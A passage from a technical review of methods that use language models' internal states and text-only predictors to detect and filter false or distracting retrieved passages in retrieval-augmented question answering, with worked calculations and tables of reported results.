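Liu and colleagues compared scores for two passages on the same question. A deployed system may have only one passage, or several that are all false, so it needs a minimum score for trusting a passage. That minimum is much harder to set if scores vary from question to question for reasons unrelated to the passage.

Suppose a score is the sum of three parts:

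score = question effect + 0.3 if the passage is correct + noise

The question effect has a standard deviation of 1, and the noise for each passage has a standard deviation of 0.2. All the parts are independent, and the first and last follow normal distributions. (These numbers are invented.)

When two passages are on the same question, the question effect cancels in the difference between their scores. This difference has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.283. The correct passage therefore scores higher with probability Φ(0.3/0.283), about 86%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

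When the two passages are on different questions, the question effects remain in the difference between their scores. The difference still has a mean of 0.3, but its standard deviation is √(1² + 1² + 0.2² + 0.2²), or 1.44. The correct passage therefore scores higher only 58% of the time, an AUC of 0.58. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect passages, even the best single cut-off would classify only 56% of them correctly.

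The actual question effect may be smaller, but it probably exists. The parametric knowledge score (part of Ψ) and the question-only probe from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues both predicted success without any passage, so internals vary with the question itself.

When a search returns several passages for a question, the system can compare them with each other. The correct and incorrect passages in the TriviaQA test were nearly identical, but real passages differ in length, style and detail. If these differences raised the noise in the example from 0.2 to 0.5, the success rate for comparing passages on the same question would fall from 86% to 66%.

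One possible remedy is to score an unrelated reference passage for each question and subtract that score from the retrieved passage's score. If the question affects both scores equally and the noise stays at 0.2, a correct passage would outrank an incorrect one on a different question 77% of the time. The model would have to produce an extra answer.

Liu and colleagues could check for the problem in their existing data by pooling the scores from all questions and calculating an ordinary AUC. Zeng and colleagues' classifiers have already passed a harder test, since they used one decision rule across many questions, but those questions came from the same datasets as the training examples.

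### New subjects, long answers and several documents

A detector that works on one dataset may fail on another. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to detect wrong answers and tested them across ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews. They used two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

The probes did well on familiar data, especially when they used the tokens that contained the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. For Mistral 7B Instruct, their AUC was 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on mathematics, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the best score based on output probabilities.

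Orgad and colleagues tested probes on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. The AUC was usually still above 0.5, but it was rarely better than that of a score that used only the model's output. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. The researchers conclude that models have several skill-specific representations of truthfulness instead of a universal one.

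Their measure was also generous, because it counted a reversed score as a success. If a probe had an AUC of 0.3 on a new dataset, they recorded it as 0.7. An operator would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know to reverse the score.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report better transfer. They compared a direction trained on TriviaQA with a classifier based on the question's text and with the model's stated confidence. The direction beat the better of these by 5 to 18 AUC points on questions about cities, 10 to 22 on people's birth years and 28 to 39 on simple arithmetic, but it failed on mathematical word problems. They did not compare it with output probabilities, so their results could be compatible with those of Orgad and colleagues.

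These probes predict wrong answers, not false passages. There is less evidence on how well probes that judge passages transfer. ProbeRAG's conflict detector lost only a moderate amount of accuracy on new datasets, but it tests whether a passage agrees with the model's memory, so this result doesn't show how well a probe for truth would transfer.

Long answers are harder for detectors to judge. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detectors on RAGTruth, which includes summaries and other long texts. All had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than guessing. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several subjects, the two best probes reached about 0.91.

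The RAGTruth result conflicts with the AUCs of 0.73 to 0.86 that ReDeEP and LUMINA achieved with the Llama 2 models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu do not appear to have included either method. They held out a fifth of their 500 answers for testing, so each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.12, which is too small to explain the whole gap.

Part of the reason may be that their own probes average hidden states over the whole answer, which could hide a short false statement in a long summary. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) instead applies a probe to every token as a model reasons about text and images. Tokens that involve a conflict were so rare that the researchers had to give them extra weight in training, because the probe could otherwise have learned to predict "no conflict" every time.

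When a prompt contains several passages, the hidden state at its end might reveal a conflict but not which passage caused it. Jin and colleagues and ProbeRAG avoid this problem by processing chunks or facts separately, but the model then can't detect contradictions between passages. Those contradictions may be the best available clue when the model has no memory of the answer.

### Information that a model contains but does not use

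A probe can also detect information that has little effect on the model's answer. Orgad and colleagues had models generate 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose the one most likely to be right. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions. One group consisted of questions that the model usually answered with the same error but answered correctly at least once. For these questions, the model's hidden states helped the probe identify the right answer.

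One causal test is to remove the direction w that a probe has found from a hidden state h:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

For example, removing the direction w = (1, 0) from the state (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). If removing w changes the model's answer but removing random directions of similar strength does not, the model probably relied on information along w.

*When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) uses this kind of test on prompts in which retrieved text conflicts with a procedure the model should follow. The researchers removed learned directions from new examples and measured how far the margin between the candidate answers recovered. Removing directions linked to the specific misleading detail had a clear effect, while removing those linked to the surrounding wording had smaller effects that varied by model. The detail and the wording both seem to influence the answer, so the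 harm doesn't come only from copying a word.

Schouten and colleagues moved the representation of a supporting statement along the truth direction, towards "false", in layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B. The probe then gave conclusions that followed from the statement a probability up to about 10 percentage points lower. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction when it relates one statement to another. But they measured the effect along that same direction, not by whether the model's answer changed.

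The experiments that replaced hidden states, switched off attention heads or amplified feed-forward layers did not test a signal that separates true passages from false ones. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues altered the signals behind their classifiers and scores, so it is unclear whether the models use those signals.

Even if removing a direction from a model's hidden states changes its answer, this does not show that the direction represents truth. The direction might reflect how directly a passage addresses the question, in which case removing it could change the answer whether the passage is true or false. Correcting an answer by editing hidden states requires a signal that affects the output, but a filter can use one that does not, provided it still identifies bad passages in new data.

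## Acting on the signal: filtering, falling back on memory and correcting the answer

A model can recognise an unhelpful passage and still answer less accurately because of it. In Liu and colleagues' TriviaQA tests, Llama 3 8B usually reported more confidence with the correct passage than with an irrelevant one, yet the irrelevant passage lowered its accuracy.

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe a similar gap in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*. Their models' hidden states encoded where the answer was in a long prompt, but the models often failed to use that information.

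Detecting a bad passage does not change the answer unless another part of the system acts on the result. That part can remove the passage, replace the answer the model gave using it, or alter the model's computation. Most of these interventions help more against irrelevant and distracting passages than against false ones.

### Removing passages before the model answers

Zeng and colleagues built a filter from their hidden-state classifiers. For each question, the system retrieves ten passages. One classifier predicts whether the model already knows the answer, and another discards unhelpful passages. A third discards passages that contradict the model's memory, but only when the model seems to know the answer. The model then answers from the two highest-ranked passages that remain. Without the filter, it answers from the top two search results.

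Zeng and colleagues tested the filter against falsehoods by planting false passages in the search collection for 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from PopQA. The table shows how often Mistral 7B was correct on those questions and on the others.

| Passages given to Mistral 7B | Natural Questions, planted | Natural Questions, others | PopQA, planted | PopQA, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
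| None | 97.2% | 20.1% | 98.0% | 15.6% |
| Top two, unfiltered | 29.0% | 24.4% | 56.0% | 48.6% |
| Filtered by asking the model to reason step by step | 30.2% | 24.2% | 56.0% | 47.0% |
| Filtered by Self-RAG | 32.3% | 26.1% | 60.7% | 50.6% |
| Filtered by the PCA classifiers | 70.7% | 29.8% | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| Filtered by the contrastive classifiers | 72.5% | 32.4% | 72.6% | 57.6% |

Zeng and colleagues chose the planted questions because Mistral could answer them, so it was bound to score near 100% without passages. The 97.2% in the top row is therefore not evidence against retrieval. Choosing the questions this way also favours the filter, because on these questions a passage that contradicts the model's memory is false.

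Even so, the contrastive classifiers recovered 44 points on the planted Natural Questions items, while asking the model to judge the passages recovered about one. The classifiers also helped on the questions with no planted passages, by 8 points on Natural Questions and 9 on PopQA. That gain must come mainly from removing unhelpful text, which lets useful passages from lower in the ranking take its place.

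After filtering, Mistral still scored 25 points lower on the Natural Questions items with planted passages than it did from memory alone. Zeng and colleagues found that the filter removed almost all of the false passages, so most of the remaining loss probably comes from unhelpful passages that got through. Llama 2 7B came much closer to its unaided score, answering 73.2% of these questions correctly without passages, 34.7% with unfiltered passages and 70.0% after filtering.

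The system could avoid some of the loss by skipping retrieval whenever it predicts that the model can answer from memory. That would be risky, because the classifier often makes this prediction for questions that most models can't answer. On the questions without planted passages, Mistral answered correctly from memory alone at most a fifth of the time.

### How many true passages a filter loses

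When false passages are rare, a filter with a respectable accuracy can discard more true passages than false ones.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 questions with one passage each, and 100 of the passages are false. The other 900 are correct. If the filter rejects a passage, the model answers without one. The change in the number of right answers is

N · [f · s · g − (1 − f) · e · b]

where N is the number of passages and f is the share that are false. The filter catches a share s of the false passages and wrongly rejects a share e of the correct ones. Removing a false passage raises the chance of a right answer by g, and removing a correct one lowers it by b.

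The example is invented, but the error rates of two filters in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall of Zeng and colleagues' contradiction classifiers. The values of g and b come from Liu and colleagues' TriviaQA results. For Llama 3 8B, g is 0.35 and b is 0.18, and for Qwen 2.5 3B, they are about 0.13 and 0.38.

| Filter | s | e | False passages removed | Correct passages lost | Right answers, Llama 3 8B | Right answers, Qwen 2.5 3B |
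|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9 | +30 | +9 |
| PCA | 92% | 10% | 92 | 90 | +16 | −22 |
| A weaker filter | 80% | 20% | 80 | 180 | −4 | −58 |

The contrastive classifier was only four points more accurate than the PCA classifier on the contradiction task, but when one passage in ten is false, the PCA classifier discards ten times as many correct passages. Qwen 2.5 3B would do better with no filter than with the PCA one, because it has less stored knowledge and so depends more on the passages.

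The calculation assumes that the passages the filter rejects have average effects, but in practice a passage's effect is linked to its chance of being rejected. The published error rates cover only questions that Mistral could answer, where losing a correct passage does little harm. On other questions the loss would matter more, and the filter would also reject some passages that correct the model's errors. Retrieving several passages per question reduces the harm, since another passage may contain the same answer.

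### Falling back on the answer from memory

A system can let the model answer with the passage and then decide whether to keep the answer, rather than judging the passage in advance. In an early version that Yoran and colleagues tested in 2023, the model answers twice, once with the passage and once without. A separate model with 407 million parameters then estimates the probability of entailment, meaning that the passage supports the question and answer taken together. If that probability is below 0.5, the system uses the answer given without the passage. For questions that need several steps, the passages must also support every intermediate answer.

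This check uses only text, not the answering model's internals. A hidden-state classifier could trigger the same fallback, so the results are a useful guide to what the fallback can achieve. The table gives scores out of 100 for Llama 2 13B on five question sets. The scoring rule differs between sets. The questions in 2WikiMQA and Bamboogle spell out the steps needed to answer them, and those in Fermi require rough numerical estimates.

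| Question set | No passage | Top search result | Top result, with check | Random passage | Random passage, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 62.7 | 55.2 | 26.3 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 66.2 | 52.7 | 65.6 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 13.8 | 27.7 |

With random passages, the check returned the model to almost exactly its score without passages. It can't do much better, because the fallback answer is the one the model gives without a passage. With useful passages, the check lowered the score. On 2WikiMQA, retrieval raised the score by 21 points, and the check reduced that gain by 14.

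The entailment score was a poor guide to whether retrieval had helped. On Natural Questions, the top search result received a low entailment probability (under one third) for about 33% of questions, yet retrieval improved accuracy on those questions by 11 points, the same gain as where the probability was high. Yoran and colleagues read cases where retrieval had produced the right answer despite a low score. In about half of them, the checking model had made a mistake. In others, the passage did not directly state the answer, and the answering model may have combined the passage with what it remembered.

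They suggest looking instead at how the passage affects the probability of the generated text. Liu and colleagues' contextual log-likelihood gain is a measure of this kind, though computing it requires knowing the right answer.

A false passage also passes the check if the model copies its answer.

Fine-tuning the model on a mixture of good and bad passages worked better than the check. On Natural Questions, the fine-tuned model scored 45.7 with the top search result and 33.8 with a random passage. It also needs no detector when it answers, but the operator must be able to train the model.

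### Choosing between passage and memory word by word

A model may draw on a retrieved passage for one word of its answer and on memory for the next. Tok-RAG, the system that Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) present in *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore chooses between the two at every token. It runs the model with and without the retrieved passages in parallel. If both runs predict the same token, Tok-RAG uses it; otherwise it picks one of the two predictions. Both runs then continue from the text with the chosen token added.

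The theory behind the choice treats the model's prediction as a mixture of two sources, one shaped by the retrieved texts and the other by the model's own knowledge. Each source is a setting of a hidden variable, or "concept", z. The concept inferred from the retrieved texts is z*. The weight of the model's own concepts against z* depends on the difference

KL(p_R(r) ‖ p(r | z)) − KL(p_R(r) ‖ p(r | z*))

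Here r is a retrieved passage, p_R is the word distribution of the retrieved texts, p is the model's distribution, and KL is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Xu and colleagues call the first term the benefit, because it measures how much the texts contain that the model would not already predict. The second term, which they call the detriment, measures how far the model's predictions stay from the texts even given the concept those texts suggest. They interpret this distance as resistance from a model with high confidence in its own knowledge.

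The weak point is the interpretation of the first term. Xu and colleagues justify it by assuming that the retrieved text is perfect, so the model ought to learn anything in it that it did not expect. But a false passage is also far from what the model expects, and the same distance would then measure how much falsehood the passage could add.

Neither term is practical to compute for each word, so the researchers derive a substitute. They average the vectors of all the words in the vocabulary, giving more weight to the words that score higher under a prediction. This produces one vector for the prediction with passages (w_RAG), one for the prediction without them (w_LLM) and one for the passages themselves (w_R). The system keeps the token from the run with passages if

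cos(w_RAG, w_R) ≥ cos(w_RAG, w_LLM)

and otherwise uses the token from memory.

The model doesn't output w_R, so Tok-RAG estimates it from the model's internals. In Llama 2 7B, attention to the passages rises through the middle layers and peaks around layer 23 of 32. After that, the passages begin to change the word distribution sharply. Tok-RAG picks a layer around this turning point and combines its attention weights with the similarity between word vectors.

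The rule is least effective when a false passage has completely misled the model. Suppose the passage leads the model to predict "Thanet", while the run without passages predicts "Sheppey". If the model has fully adopted the passage's answer, w_RAG will be close to w_R and far from w_LLM, and the rule keeps "Thanet". It restores "Sheppey" only if the model's memory still shifts its prediction away from the passage.

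Xu and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B with varying shares of distracting passages, which ranked in the top ten search results but were irrelevant to the question. They did not add deliberately false passages. The table compares results for the lowest and highest shares.

| Method | TriviaQA: all distracting | TriviaQA: none | WebQuestions: all distracting | WebQuestions: none | SQuAD: all distracting | SQuAD: none |
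|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 43.8% | 81.9% | 23.9% | 53.1% | 8.6% | 67.2% |
| Entailment filter | 50.8% | 79.1% | 30.7% | 52.8% | 9.9% | 60.5% |
| Fine-tuning on mixed passages | 49.2% | 82.3% | 30.0% | 54.3% | 10.5% | 66.0% |
| Tok-RAG | 53.5% | 85.7% | 32.9% | 57.3% | 12.8% | 68.1% |

Tok-RAG did best in all six columns, and it helped even when no passage was distracting. The entailment filter again raised accuracy when the passages were bad and lowered it when they were good, most clearly on SQuAD, a set of questions people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs.

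A separate test measured the selection rule alone, on cases where exactly one of the two runs predicted the right next token. On Natural Questions, the rule had an AUC of 0.71 for Llama 2 7B, but only 0.59 for Mistral 7B and 0.58 for OPT 6.7B. The accuracy results in the table all come from Llama 2 7B, so the gains for the other two models may be smaller.

### Predicting which passages a model can use

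Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, leave the answering model alone and train a small language model, about the size of BERT, to predict how useful each passage will be to it. They first have the answering model respond to each training question with one passage at a time. The passage's utility is

υ = (a + e) / 2

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and e is the degree to which the passage entails the answer. The small model learns to give the more useful of two passages a higher score, and also to predict a directly. Afterwards it needs only the text of the question and the passage.

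The label rewards support as well as correctness, which gives some odd results for the Kent question if we treat entailment as all or nothing:

- With a correct passage, the answer "Sheppey" gives a utility of 1.
- With the false passage about Thanet, the answer "Thanet" is wrong but fully supported, so the utility is 0.5.
- With the umbrella passage, "Sheppey" recalled from memory is right but unsupported, and the utility is again 0.5.
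- With the umbrella passage, a refusal gives a utility of 0.

The ranking part of the training therefore teaches the predictor to score a convincing falsehood above an irrelevant passage that makes the model refuse. Training it to predict correctness partly offsets this, since both cases count as failures. A small model that stores few facts would also have trouble distinguishing two sentences that differ only in the island's name.

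To flag questions that the answering model will probably get wrong, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata take the highest utility among five retrieved passages. A low maximum suggests that none of them will help. They compared this with perplexity and with a method that samples ten more answers and asks the model whether its main answer is true. These are the AUCs for Gemma 2 9B, based on about 400 questions per set:

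| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | SQuAD | PopQA | RefuNQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Asking about sampled answers | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Passage utility | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The predictor's largest lead was on RefuNQ, which includes questions about things that don't exist. The answering model tends to make up an answer to these questions and then say it is correct when asked. But for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the predictor's AUC was 0.78, lower than the 0.88 from asking about sampled answers.

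An operator can use these scores to withhold answers. Gemma 2 27B was right 65% of the time when it answered every question, and 74% of the time when it answered only the four-fifths with the best scores. An operator can also use the scores to reorder the passages. With ten passages in the prompt, the order made no difference to Gemma 2 9B's average accuracy of 67%. With only the top five, three or one, the model was more accurate when the predictor ranked the passages than when the search system did.

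These results are a serious challenge to methods based on internals. An operator can apparently learn much of what they need to know about relevance and difficulty from text, given enough past answers. The experiments used a separate predictor for each answering model and question set, except RefuNQ, which used the predictor trained on SQuAD. They did not include planted false passages like those in Zeng and colleagues' test, so the two approaches have not been compared on the problem where the model's memory should matter most.

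### Changing the model's computation

Sun and colleagues, who developed ReDeEP, also used their findings to correct answers while the model writes them. Their method, Add Attention Reduce FFN (AARF), strengthens the copying heads and weakens the knowledge FFNs. In the notation of the residual stream, the update at an affected layer becomes

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a′(i, l) + s · f(i, l)

where a′ is the attention output after the method has multiplied the copying heads' contributions by a factor above 1, and s is a factor below 1. ReDeEP's hallucination score is the natural trigger.

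Sun and colleagues report that AARF made the answers of Llama models more truthful. They measured truthfulness by how close the answers were to the retrieved text, which they assumed was accurate.

Whether the correction helps depends on this assumption. If the passage is right and the model is about to write "Thanet" from memory, ReDeEP would flag the answer, and strengthening the copying heads should push the model towards the correct answer, "Sheppey". If the passage is wrong and the model is about to write "Sheppey" from memory, ReDeEP would flag that answer too, and the same adjustment would push the model towards the passage's wrong answer, "Thanet".

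Niu and colleagues did nearly the opposite: they switched off the heads that carry context words forward, which suppressed distracting answers. An operator still needs to know which way to adjust the heads, and neither intervention provides that information. A classifier that judges passages could provide it, but once it has identified a false passage, removing the passage is simpler than adjusting the heads and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

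### Access, computation and storage

The responses differ sharply in what they require from the answering model.

| Response | Access to the answering model | Extra work for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering with hidden-state classifiers | Hidden states | The model reads each candidate passage with the question |
| Entailment check with fallback | Text only | A second answer and a run of a small model |
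| Choosing word by word | Hidden states, attention weights and output scores | A parallel run without passages |
| Passage-utility predictor | Text only, plus past answers for training | A run of a small model for each passage |
| Changing attention and feed-forward layers | Ability to alter the computation | A hallucination score while the model writes |

A filter that considers ten passages and keeps two makes the model read about five times as much passage text as the final prompt contains. The model doesn't have to generate any text while filtering and can read the ten passages in parallel. But the operator can't compute the hidden states for the whole collection in advance, because the last token's state depends on the question as well as the passage.

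Xu and colleagues found that Tok-RAG raised graphics memory use from 17.5 to 24.0 gigabytes and time from 1.95 to 2.24 seconds, while raising average accuracy on the three question sets from 52.0% to 56.1%. The utility predictor needs five runs of a small model for five passages, whereas the method that samples ten extra answers needs eleven full answers from the large model and another call to judge them.

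The storage a method needs depends on which internals it reads. In a model with 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and hidden states of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, one hidden state takes about 8 kilobytes, which is all a simple probe needs. Keeping every state at every layer for a 2,000-token prompt takes about 0.5 gigabytes. A complete set of attention weights for the same prompt would take about 8 gigabytes. However, the external context score needs only the weights from the answer's tokens to the passage, which take about 40 megabytes for a ten-token answer.

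The provider of a closed model decides what the operator can see. Or (2026) used token probabilities from GPT-4o mini, so these have been available for at least one closed model, but they are not enough to run a hidden-state classifier, Tok-RAG or AARF. None of the experiments described here read a closed model's hidden states. An operator without access to them can use the methods that need only text, or run an open model alongside the closed one and use the open model's hidden states to filter passages. The filter would detect conflicts with the open model's memory, so if that model is smaller and has learned fewer facts, the filter will miss false passages that contradict only what the larger model has learned.
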